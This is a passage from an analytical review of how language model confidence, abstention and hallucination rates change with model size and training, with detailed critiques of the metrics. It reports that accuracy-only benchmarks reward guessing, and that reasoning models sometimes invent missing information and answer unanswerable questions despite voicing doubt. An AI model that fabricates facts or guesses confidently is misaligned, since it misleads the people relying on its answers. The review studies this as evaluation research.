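The chat models had a slope of 0.732, close to the 0.75 in the imaginary rule at the start of this section. Their confidence rose only about 27 points for every 100-point rise in the actual probability. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty.

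The reasoning models were much better calibrated because they reported lower, more appropriate confidence. Higher accuracy cannot explain the difference, since both groups came close to the best possible average score of 56.8% and were less than two points apart. This makes LifeEval stronger evidence than Shen's test, where accuracy explained nearly all of the difference.

Why the reasoning models did better is less clear, because they differ from the chat models in age, developer and probably size, as well as training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which counted as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, about the same as a typical reasoning model. More reasoning does not always help. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* cites a study in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and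 0.121 with high effort.

The two Llama models are a better test of size because they come from the same family. The larger one made better guesses but was seven points more overconfident. On a fixed set of questions, regression would normally make the more accurate model less overconfident, so this difference looks like a real change in confidence. But this is a single pair of models on an unusual task. On the science and reading questions, the smaller Llama, with 8 billion parameters, was the only one of the eleven models that was not underconfident. It also has the steeper slope in the table, so its confidence responded less to difficulty.

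LifeEval is a limited test of self-knowledge. Nobody can know when a particular person will die, so the uncertainty doesn't come from gaps in the model's knowledge. A model could do well by recalling life tables and calculating the right probability, yet be unable to judge whether it has correctly recalled the capital of Australia.

How researchers handled unusual responses could also affect the results on all the question sets. Michael and colleagues left out responses they could not interpret, including 54 in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe". They then kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable response, which reduced the 230 law school puzzles to 86. In ConfidenceBench, by contrast, ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions.

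### Well calibrated but uninformative

The largest Gemma 3 model in Shen's study, with 12 billion parameters, got 89.2% of the science questions right and had a calibration error of only 0.068. But its discrimination score was 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the mistakes.

Calibration is easy to fix after training. Shen used 200 questions to fit a formula that converts a model's stated confidence into a more realistic number. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, which was right 25.5% of the time on the science test, this reduced the calibration error from 0.687 to 0.030. But Shen proves that any formula that keeps answers in the same order of confidence leaves discrimination unchanged, and here it stayed at 0.516. The corrected model would report close to 25% confidence on most questions, which is accurate on average but would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

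Shen then examined which models could keep wrong answers to 20% or less of the questions they answered if they passed low-confidence questions to a person. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test did so with enough statistical certainty, and all three involved the two largest Qwen models. No combination met a 10% limit.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, found a similar problem in commercial models. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer. Gemini 3 Flash's claims about its knowledge matched its results 90.7% of the time, the best of the three commercial models tested. But it claimed to know 96.3% of the answers and got 92.7% right, so always saying "yes" would have matched 92.7% of the time. On a measure of how well a model distinguishes what it knows from what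 it doesn't, which corrects for the tendency to say "yes", Gemini scored 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A score of 0 means the model can't tell the difference.

Discrimination rose with size among the Qwen2.5 models in that study, from 0.20 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.29 at 3 billion and 0.64 at 7 billion. Shen's results for the same family show a similar trend. This is some evidence that larger models' confidence better separates their right answers from their wrong ones. It avoids the weakness of the calibration results because it does not depend on average confidence.

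Training can also improve discrimination without making a model larger. Park and colleagues trained the models to match their claims of knowledge to their results, and the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.29 to 1.02. That is slightly above GPT-5.2's score, although the small model answered only 51% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 85%. But Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) report in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that instruction tuning worsens calibration.

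### Discrimination scores have artifacts too

The usual discrimination score depends on the mix of questions as well as on how accurately a model estimates its chances of answering them correctly. The two imaginary models with familiar and unfamiliar questions are both perfectly calibrated, but the small one scores 0.70 and the large one 0.78. If 950 of the 1,000 questions were familiar to a still larger model, its score would fall to 0.63, because most of its errors would be on familiar questions, where high confidence is justified. Discrimination can therefore seem to rise or fall with ability when calibration has not changed.

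Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, measured how much this matters in practice by giving GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks with two possible answers each, such as deciding whether someone had removed the word "the" from a sentence. Across tasks and models, the usual score correlated at 0.9 with ability at the task itself.

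They therefore also calculated metacognitive efficiency (meta-*d*′/*d*′), which McIntosh and colleagues had used to adjust for students' ability at the task. GPT-5's discrimination score varied significantly from task to task, but its efficiency did not. Mistral's model on one task had higher efficiency but a lower discrimination score than DeepSeek's model on another. A rise in the discrimination score with model size may therefore partly reflect greater ability at the task.

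Efficiency also has limits, as the history of one study shows. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compared four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the words of their answers. The paper's three versions each reach a different conclusion about accuracy.

An early version used meta-*d*′/*d*′. That ratio needs a task with two possible answers, and open-ended questions have no such choice to measure. Forcing the data into this form pushes the ratio towards 1, so the differences between models that remained did not measure efficiency. The next version replaced it with

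information score = *I*(correctness; confidence) / *H*(correctness)

Here *H* is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty confidence removes. The result reversed. On both sets of questions, more accurate models had less informative confidence, without exception (a rank correlation of −1.00).

Then Cacioli found a fault in the scoring program. It accepted an answer only if it closely resembled one on the approved list, so it marked many long answers wrong even when they contained the right one. This affected the wordiest model most. After a correction, the rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on one set of questions and to 0.00 on the other, and Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse link. A manual check found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected program still marked wrong were right, and this error rate varied between models by a factor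 of 2.4.

Four models were too few to establish a link between accuracy and informative confidence, since a perfect inverse ranking would occur by chance once in 24 times. They were also too similar in size to test the effect of scale. But larger studies should still guard against the scoring error. When a program marks a right answer wrong, it lowers measured accuracy, raises apparent overconfidence and distorts discrimination. Faults in a test can also make models look better. Shen found that the version of TruthfulQA used in that study listed the correct answer first in all 817 questions, and shuffled the options before testing. Otherwise, a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%.

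### Questions on which every model agrees

Even good discrimination may reflect general information about which questions are hard. A model could separate most of its right and wrong answers by assigning higher confidence to questions about famous events than to questions about obscure ones, without using any information about its own abilities.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* tests this with 20 models and six sets of questions. Moran and Whiting asked each model whether it could answer a question, then calculated how closely the models' shared pattern of confidence matched their shared pattern of success. On a version of SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.591. To remove questions on which nearly all models agreed, they then kept only those that 10% to 90% of models answered correctly and 10% to 90% said they could answer. The correlation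 fell to 0.230 on SQuAD, and from 0.431 to 0.075 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems.

The method probably caused part of this fall. Removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of both confidence and success, which usually weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship is unchanged. But the correlation hardly changed (0.360 before and 0.344 after) on another set of mathematics problems, when the researchers asked whether a model that had succeeded could have done so with less information.

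Their comparison of pairs of models avoids this problem. If one model predicts that it can answer a question and another predicts that it can't, the first should be more likely to get it right. The researchers found that it was only very slightly more likely to, and on most sets of questions the difference disappeared when they compared models of similar accuracy. In six of seven tests, the average confidence of all the models also predicted a model's success better than that model's own confidence did, even when the model was asked 20 times. This is good evidence that a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is in general, and reflects little about that model's particular strengths.

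How often a model answers "yes" also seems to depend partly on its general tendency to express confidence. Models that were more confident than others on one set of questions tended to be more confident on the rest, and a model's overall confidence poorly predicted its overall accuracy. A new model could therefore be more overconfident than an older one because its developer trained it to sound surer, whether or not it is more capable.

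Mathematics seemed to be an exception, because differences in confidence still predicted success among models of similar accuracy. But many of the reasoning models, when asked whether they could solve a problem, had solved it first and based their confidence on the result. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, although a user who wants a reliable confidence score may not care. The reasoning models may have done well on LifeEval for a similar reason, since they can calculate a person's chances of survival before stating their confidence.

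## Do larger models answer when they should decline?

Confidence is most useful when a model acts on it by declining the questions it would probably get wrong. The larger Qwen2.5 models had somewhat better information about which of their answers were wrong, but a model can have that information and still answer every question. Zhou and colleagues concluded that scaling and shaping "exchange avoidance for more incorrectness". That describes the outputs they counted, but it doesn't show that larger models have lost a habit of declining, because the smaller ones may never have had it.

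### Non-answers that are not refusals

The avoidance category in the *Nature* study includes non-conforming output, explanations that the question is beyond the model's knowledge (epistemic avoidance), and explanations that answering would be wrong (ethical avoidance). Users want only epistemic avoidance from a model that can't answer correctly, but the raw models' avoidance was mostly non-conforming output.

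Suppose a small raw model produces text that can be read as an answer to 40% of questions, and 20% of those answers are right. A large shaped-up model answers 95% of the questions, and 60% of those answers are right. Both models produce rambling text for the remaining questions.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 57% |
| Incorrect | 32% | 38% |
| Non-conforming | 60% | 5% |
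| Wrong-answer share | 35% | 88% |
| Wrong, per answer given | 80% | 40% |

The large model gives more wrong answers than the small one, and its wrong-answer share is two and a half times as high. But when it does answer, it is wrong half as often. Neither model ever actually declined a question.

Deliberate declining can increase while avoidance falls. If the large model had said "I don't know" to the last 5% of questions, total avoidance would still have fallen from 60% to 5%, but epistemic avoidance would have risen from zero to 5%. Something like this may have happened in the *Nature* study, where the shaped-up models' avoidance was more often an admission of ignorance. The combined avoidance figures therefore can't show whether the models deliberately declined less often.

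Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, make a more basic objection to tests of raw models, which they call base models. Their subject is reasoning, but the argument also applies to declining to answer. Developers train raw models to produce likely continuations of text, which may not be correct. For example, a textbook might give a wrong answer to a question and then explain the mistake. A raw model that continues a multiple-choice question with "C. The answer is incorrect because..." has imitated such a textbook well, but a scoring program that reads only the "C" will mark it wrong.

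Chan and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," which a model can validly complete with "Sam made dinner." If the second sentence is "Sam made dinner" instead, it does not follow that Ann had lunch. They gave 13 raw models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, 7,600 prompts of each kind. Most of the models usually completed both kinds with the half of the first sentence that the second sentence had not repeated. This produced valid conclusions in one set and invalid ones in the other, so neither result is much evidence of how well the models reason logically.

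When a raw model fails, we can't tell whether it lacked the ability or wasn't attempting the task. Chan and colleagues call this the "instruction-following confound." It affects both outcomes in the wrong-answer share, because non-conforming output is not a refusal and some of the "wrong answers" may not be attempts to answer.

They consider the objection that developers now mix questions with correct answers into the initial training data, which blurs the line between raw and shaped-up models. They accept this, but reply that the initial data also includes faulty reasoning and wrong answers, whereas developers select the later training examples for correctness.

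Despite this objection, the raw models' results are reasonable evidence about ability. In the *Nature* study, their accuracy fell as questions became harder for people, which would be strange if their output had nothing to do with answering. But the results are poor evidence about whether models decline when they should. A fairer test of that would compare shaped-up models of different sizes and count only epistemic avoidance.

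### Gibberish is easier to spot

Zhou and colleagues can reply that users don't care whether a non-answer was deliberate. Someone who asks for a city and gets a list of quiz questions knows to look elsewhere, but may believe the name of the wrong city, as participants in their human study accepted many wrong answers. The researchers describe avoidance, intentional or not, as a buffer, and warn that losing it may lead users to trust a model too much at first and be let down later.

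How much harm this does depends on how convincing the errors are. Suppose users of the two imaginary models ignore the rambling and believe a quarter of the wrong answers. For every 100 questions, they believe 8 wrong answers from the small model and 9.5 from the large one. But if the large model's errors are more plausible, so that users believe 10% of the small model's wrong answers and 40% of the large one's, the totals are about 3 for the small model and 15 for the large one.

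That would be a serious change for the worse, and a good reason to report wrong answers as a share of all questions. Even so, about 21% of the answers users accept from the large model would be wrong, compared with 29% from the small one. People would also use the two models differently. Hardly anyone would rely on a model that gets 8% of questions right, so its errors would do little damage.

### A ratio that rises while errors fall

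The wrong-answer share can mislead even if every non-answer is a sincere "I don't know". For example, a model might take a test of 1,000 questions, some of which it knows, some of which it half knows, and some of which it knows nothing about. It answers all the known questions correctly. It also answers every half-known question and gets half of them right. It declines 80% of the questions it knows nothing about and gets the other 20% wrong. A larger model follows the same policy but knows more.

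| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions | 600 | 100 |
| Half-known questions | 200 | 200 |
| Known questions | 200 | 700 |
| Correct | 300 | 800 |
| Declined | 480 | 80 |
| Wrong | 220 | 120 |
| Wrong-answer share | 31% | 60% |

The larger model makes 100 fewer errors, but its wrong-answer share nearly doubles. With *U* unknown and *H* half-known questions, the ratio is

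wrong-answer share = (0.2*U* + 0.5*H*) / (*U* + 0.5*H*)

Wrong answers make up 20% of failures on unknown questions and 100% on half-known ones, which the model never declines. The overall share is an average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. When unknown questions become scarce, half-known ones account for most failures, and the overall share rises towards 100% without any change in how the model treats either kind.

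This composition effect doesn't occur every time a model improves. If the larger model had 300 unknown and 100 half-known questions, both half as many as before, its wrong-answer share would still be 31%. The share rises only when the number of unknown questions falls proportionally faster than the number of half-known ones. That seems likely on a fixed test, because as a model improves, some unknown questions become half-known and replace the half-known questions it has mastered.

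Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If a test has 1,000 questions and 20 faulty entries in its key, a model that knows every answer will decline no questions and have 20 answers marked wrong, so its wrong-answer share will be 100%.

At the other extreme, a model that knows very little can get an excellent hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. A 2026 version of Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

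The wrong-answer share does have an advantage over accuracy, which falls if a test's designers remove questions that every model answers correctly. The share stays the same because it is calculated only from failures. It also allows a fair comparison between models with equal accuracy, since they have the same total number of wrong answers and refusals.

### What hallucination rates divide by

Jackson and colleagues calculate the hallucination rate for AA-Omniscience as the wrong-answer share, but with partly correct answers added to the denominator. OpenAI's figure of 75% wrong for o4-mini is a share of all questions, so it is not comparable with the hallucination rate.

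AA-Omniscience avoids some of the *Nature* study's problems. It instructs models to be clear when they don't know an answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The example prompts in the *Nature* paper include no such instruction. AA-Omniscience's grading model also counts a response as declined if the model being tested says it doesn't know and then mentions possible answers. Even with these instructions, 35 of the 36 models attempted at least 65% of the questions, and the other attempted 42%.

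Two of those models, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, can be compared fairly because each answered 39% of the questions correctly. Their hallucination rates, the share of the other 61% that they answered wrongly, were 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%. Both rates have the same denominator, so GPT-5's higher rate means it was worse at declining here.

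The 2026 results need the same conversion. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can combine it with one other published figure to estimate the share of all questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly, or declined.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
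| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly correct | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding. Leaving partly correct answers aside, about a quarter of Fable's answers are wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's, so Fable's 69% does not mean that most of its answers are wrong. Carbon also gave far fewer wrong answers as a share of all questions, so its advantage is not an artifact of the ratio. Carbon's results show that a strong current model can have a great deal of knowledge and still decline often.

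Gemini 4 Argon had a still lower rate of 4%, but its net score was not in the top three, so it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly. The published figures don't show whether it was able to answer fewer questions than Carbon or declined more questions that it could have answered.

These comparisons across companies don't show the effect of size. Among models with publicly available parameters, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. This doesn't mean the rates rose, and the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, was among the models with low rates. Even if the hallucination rate stayed the same, models would make fewer errors as accuracy improved. In a March 2026 listing, Jackson and colleagues give accuracies of 1% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) and 31% for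 the largest (397 billion). If both had a hallucination rate of 50%, the small one would give wrong answers to about 49% of all questions and the large one to 34%.

The same listing gives Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, which is almost certainly a data error. In the original test, the model had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, so it must have got about 31% of the questions wrong. That makes its hallucination rate about 49%. The listing has no accuracy figure for the model, so the zero may stand for missing data.

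### Scoring that rewards a guess

The technical version of OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, explains why a model of any size might answer too readily. It starts with errors from the initial training. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. The paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only this initial training should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

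A finished product can avoid these errors. A simple program could answer what it can from a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never invent a fact. According to the paper, later training doesn't teach models to say "I don't know" more often because of the tests that developers try to do well on.

Most tests score models only on accuracy, so even a wild guess is worth more than declining to answer. If two models have the same knowledge and one guesses whenever the other admits uncertainty, the one that guesses will score higher.

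The paper examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading guide an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair response that contained invented facts.

OpenAI's proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is *P*, its expected score for answering is

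*P* − (1 − *P*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for declining, only when *P* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 0.9 gives 9. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, so it's best to answer when the chance of being right is above 50%. However, its instructions don't state the penalty. The paper argues that they should, because otherwise a model can't determine how cautious to be.

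Part of the remedy may already be under way. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the firm's main ranking of models, so a developer that wants to rank high has some reason to care about wrong guesses.

The argument about incentives is mathematically convincing, but it doesn't imply that larger models will decline less often, because the same scoring rewards guessing just as much in small models. The scoring could produce a trend with size only if developers trained their largest models hardest for such tests, or if the same training made larger models more likely to guess. The paper does not train models under different scoring rules to test either possibility.

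### A lower threshold or weaker discrimination

If a model does decline less often, the next step is to find out whether it has become more willing to answer or worse at recognising its likely errors. For example, a model might get 100 questions right and 100 wrong if it answered all 200. At first it declines 20 of the questions it would get right and 60 of those it would get wrong. The table shows how two changes would affect its results.

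| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Lower answering threshold | 95 | 70 | 35 |
| No discrimination | 60 | 60 | 80 |

In the second row, the model declines only 5 of the questions it would get right and 30 of those it would get wrong. It separates the two groups about as well as before, so its developer could reverse the change by raising the threshold. In the third row, the model declines 40 questions from each group. Raising the threshold would remove right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the remaining answers would be no more trustworthy.

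Moros-Daval plotted one LLaMA model's answers to addition problems at confidence thresholds from 0 to 100. The mix of correct, incorrect and avoidant responses depends on the threshold, although the model is the same in every plot. A developer could therefore make a model appear more or less cautious by changing only the threshold.

The *Nature* study leaves the cause unclear. Models declined barely more often on harder questions, which seems to show that they were poor at telling which questions they would get wrong. But models such as GPT-4 declined too rarely for us to judge how well they chose when to decline. Judging that requires confidence scores or instructions that make the model decline more often.

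### Questions that have no answer

A different approach is to use questions that no model should answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. One asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kg, without stating the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. The paper also introduces new sets, made by deleting essential information from mathematics and science problems.

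Their main measure is recall, or how often a model abstains on questions that call for abstention. These questions are the same for every model, so a more knowledgeable model isn't tested on a different mix, and recall avoids the composition effect that distorts the wrong-answer share.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect on average recall, the share of questions a model should decline that it does decline. They compared Llama 3.1 chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model. The relationship between accuracy and abstention depended on the type of question. More accurate models abstained more often when they should on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions about events too recent for them to know.

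This is the clearest evidence against the claim that larger models have become worse at declining, but it gives no reason to think that size will solve the problem. The result comes from one developer's models, and a small Llama model did the scoring. It agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, so small differences could be scoring errors. The test also measures something slightly different from the *Nature* study. Noticing that a question omits the dog's weight requires careful reading, and a model could get better at that without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know, such as the capital of Australia.

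Training had a larger effect than size. Kirichenko and colleagues followed the Tülu 3 models through successive stages of training, starting from a Llama 3.1 base model. Training on example responses and then on human preferences generally improved recall, but on questions with missing context, recall fell sharply at the first of these stages, perhaps because few of the training examples were like that. A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check as correct, reduced recall. This fits OpenAI's argument, since such a reward doesn't credit a model for saying that a problem can't be solved.

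Further training in reasoning also made models worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from, so that size and initial training were the same. Abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and it fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on. When the researchers let the reasoning model s1.1 generate longer reasoning, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

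The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. When the scoring included these doubts as well as the final answers, it also counted more abstentions on questions that did have answers. Some of the doubt was therefore indiscriminate, especially in s1.1, whose developers had trained it to stop and write "Wait". This makes doubt an uncertain sign that a model recognised that information was missing and answered anyway, which would point to a low threshold for answering.

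*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers stronger support for the threshold explanation. It reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If so, the models already have the information they need to decline, and developers need to train them to act on it.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall in both chat and reasoning models. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly. If the models couldn't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, a push towards abstaining should have made them decline both just as readily. Part of the failure therefore seems to come from a low threshold for answering. But the prompt may also have helped the models recognise unanswerable questions,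 because it listed the situations to look for. The researchers doubt that prompting can fix what they see as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty.

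## Do larger models' errors match human difficulty less well?

When a model rarely declines to answer, its users have to decide which answers to check, and the obvious way is to judge how hard each question looks. Zhou and colleagues found that this works to some extent, since nearly every model they tested did worse on harder questions. But they also reported that shaped-up models had lower difficulty concordance than raw ones. The strength of that evidence depends on the formula for concordance and the difficulty scores used in it.

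### A formula that rewards a clean break

The measure, called generality, comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021). They consider an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, and they apply the idea to people, rats and orangutans as well as computer programs.

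The calculation starts from a curve, *ψ*(*h*), which gives the share of questions a model gets right at each difficulty *h*. The area under the curve is the model's capability:

*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

Another quantity gives more weight to successes on harder questions:

*M* = ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

These combine into the spread, and generality is 1 divided by the spread:

*S* = √(2*M* − *Ψ*²)

If a model gets every question right up to difficulty *Ψ* and every question wrong beyond it, *M* equals *Ψ*²/2 and the spread is zero. If it instead got some of the easy questions wrong and the same number of hard ones right, *Ψ* would stay the same, but *M* and the spread would rise.

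Generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread, so it is infinite when the spread is zero. Zhou and colleagues therefore convert generality, *x*, into a score between 0 and 100 with the formula *x*/(*x* + 1) × 100, which equals 100/(1 + *S*).

The table applies this to five imaginary models that each get half of all questions right. Difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and the correlation is between difficulty and success rate.

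| Success curve | Correlation | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right up to 0.5, all wrong beyond | −0.87 | 0 | 100 |
| Falls steadily from 100% to 0% | −1.00 | 0.29 | 78 |
| Falls steadily from 51% to 49% | −1.00 | 0.50 | 67 |
| 50% at every difficulty | None | 0.50 | 67 |
| All wrong up to 0.5, all right beyond | +0.87 | 0.71 | 59 |

A user who knows how hard a question is can tell exactly when to stop trusting the model in the first row. The same knowledge is almost useless with the model in the third row, even though that model has a perfect correlation and the first has a weaker one.

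The score also depends on the units of difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 100, the steady fall from 100% to 0% has a spread of 29 and a score of about 3. Changing the units cannot change how the models rank on a single benchmark, but it can change how they rank on the average score over five benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues used.

### Very weak models score well

A model that gets the same share *c* of questions right at every difficulty from 0 to *q* has a spread of

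*S* = *q*√(*c*(1 − *c*))

With *q* = 1, a model that is right half the time has a spread of 0.5 and a score of 67. A model that is right 2% or 98% of the time has a spread of 0.14 and a score of 88. None of these three models does better on easier questions. The score is higher near the extremes because a curve can't spread out much when a model fails or succeeds on almost every question.

This could produce a trend without any change in how closely errors follow difficulty. Suppose a weak model's success rate falls steadily from 10% on the easiest questions to zero on the hardest, and a strong model's rate falls steadily from 100% to zero.

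| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 5% | 50% |
| Spread | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Concordance score | 85 | 78 |
| Normalised generality | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The weak model has the higher concordance score, although it fails at least 90% of the questions at every level. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recognised the problem and proposed the normalised version in the last row, which compares a model's spread with that of a flat curve of equal capability. Leaving out a final square root, it is

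1 − *S*² / (*Ψ*(*q* − *Ψ*))

The score equals 1 for a perfect step, 0 for a flat curve and −1 for a model that succeeds only on the hardest questions. By this measure, the strong model's errors follow difficulty more closely.

Zhou and colleagues evidently used the version without this correction, because *x*/(*x* + 1) makes sense only for a quantity that runs from zero to infinity. Their raw models were also less accurate than their shaped-up models, so the formula may have produced some or all of the reported drop in concordance from raw to shaped-up models. Recalculating the scores from the public data would show how much of the drop came from the formula.

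People also get low normalised scores. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people, the average score was 0.31, and about 13% scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

### How easy are the easy questions?

Zhou and colleagues' difficulty scores estimate the percentage of people who would fail a question. The paper includes three examples from each benchmark, and for two benchmarks these are enough to reconstruct the whole scale.

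The score for an addition problem depends on the number of carries, the steps in which a column adds up to ten or more. The printed sums with one, three and nine carries have scores of 35, 65 and 99. All three lie on a single logistic curve, the S-shaped function that the researchers used to convert carries into scores. The curve gives a sum with no carries a score of about 23. The same method works for anagrams, where the score depends on the number of letters.

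| Benchmark | Lowest score | Highest score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | 18 | 99 | Curve, 3 to 20 letters |
| Addition | 23 | Almost 100 | Curve, no carries upwards |
| Science | 37 | Almost 100 | Printed examples |
| Transforms | 39 | 65 | Printed examples |
| Locality | 92 | Almost 100 | Printed examples |

The question with the lowest locality score is about Toronto. Few cities are much better known, so few questions in that benchmark can score much lower. A question about Altea, a small town on the Spanish coast, scores less than one point higher. Zhou and colleagues advise caution about small differences between scores, and nearly all the differences in this benchmark must be small.

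Failures on the "easiest" locality questions are therefore ordinary errors on hard questions and poor evidence of discordance. Failures on short anagrams are better evidence, since people expect more than four in five people to solve a three-letter anagram.

The scale also barely separates the harder sums. Nine carries give a score of 98.7, and about half of the 3,142 sums probably have at least that many, because the numbers have up to 100 digits. If Zhou and colleagues calculated concordance on this scale, accuracy that fell gradually between nine and fifty carries would look almost like a perfect step. This would make the strongest models seem more concordant than they are.

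### Noise in the difficulty scores

Even a good difficulty scale misrates some questions. Suppose a model gets every question right if its true difficulty is below 50 and every other question wrong, but the ratings have a typical error (standard deviation) of 15 points. About 16% of questions rated 35 then have a true difficulty above 50, because errors exceed one standard deviation in a given direction about 16% of the time. The model therefore seems to fail 16% of these fairly easy questions. It also seems to fail 2% of questions rated 20 and to solve 16% of those rated 65.

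The perfect step has become a smooth slope. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove that when success declines along a normal curve like this one, the spread equals the curve's standard deviation, so the noise alone gives the perfect model a spread of 15. For other models the noise adds to the real spread:

measured spread² = true spread² + noise²

Models with true spreads of 5 and 20 would have measured spreads of about 16 and 25. Noise makes every model look less concordant and shrinks the differences between them, but it doesn't reverse their order if it affects them all equally.

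Noise in the difficulty ratings can create a downward trend only if it is larger in the part of the scale where strong models start to fail. Suppose the ratings had an error of 5 points around difficulty 20 and 20 points around difficulty 80. A weak model that got every question right below a true difficulty of 20 and every question wrong above it would have a spread of about 5 points, while a strong model with the same sharp cutoff at 80 would have a spread of nearly 20. Uneven noise like this is plausible when non-experts rate questions ranging from basic science to graduate chemistry, but Zhou and colleagues' published results don't show whether it happened.

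Some of the noise comes from factors the difficulty measures leave out. Zhou and colleagues note that an anagram's difficulty depends on how common the word is and how scrambled its letters are, but their score uses only the word's length. For addition, they drew the length of each number at random, from 1 to 100 digits. A sum can have few carries, and so count as easy, because one number is very short. Many of the "easiest" sums must therefore add a two- or three-digit number to one with dozens of digits. On these, a model can get the arithmetic right and still fail by miscopying a digit.

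Measuring difficulty by how many people fail a question introduces random error too. If 65% of all people can solve a question and 20 people try it, the share who solve it will typically be off by about 11 points, compared with about 5 points if 100 people try it. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is in relation to someone who was facing it and then turned right. The session later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. Their first and second answers were only moderately consistent, so one person's mistake is weak evidence that a question is hard for that person, let alone for people in general.

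The choice of difficulty measure can change the direction of a trend. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort irises into species by petal and sepal size. When they defined a hard flower as one that resembles flowers of other species, more capable programs tended to have lower normalised generality (a correlation of −0.32). When they instead used the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the same answers from the same programs gave a correlation of +0.11.

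Researchers can avoid noisy ratings by building questions with a known difficulty. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated 200 artificial grammars with up to 500 rules and asked eight models whether each grammar could produce a given string of up to 50 symbols. Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them, including OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, fell to near chance on the larger grammars. Errors can therefore follow difficulty fairly closely when it is known exactly. But this is computational difficulty, which a user could not easily judge by looking at the question.

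### Wrong answer keys

Unlike evenly distributed noise in the difficulty scores, wrong answer keys can create a downward trend by themselves.

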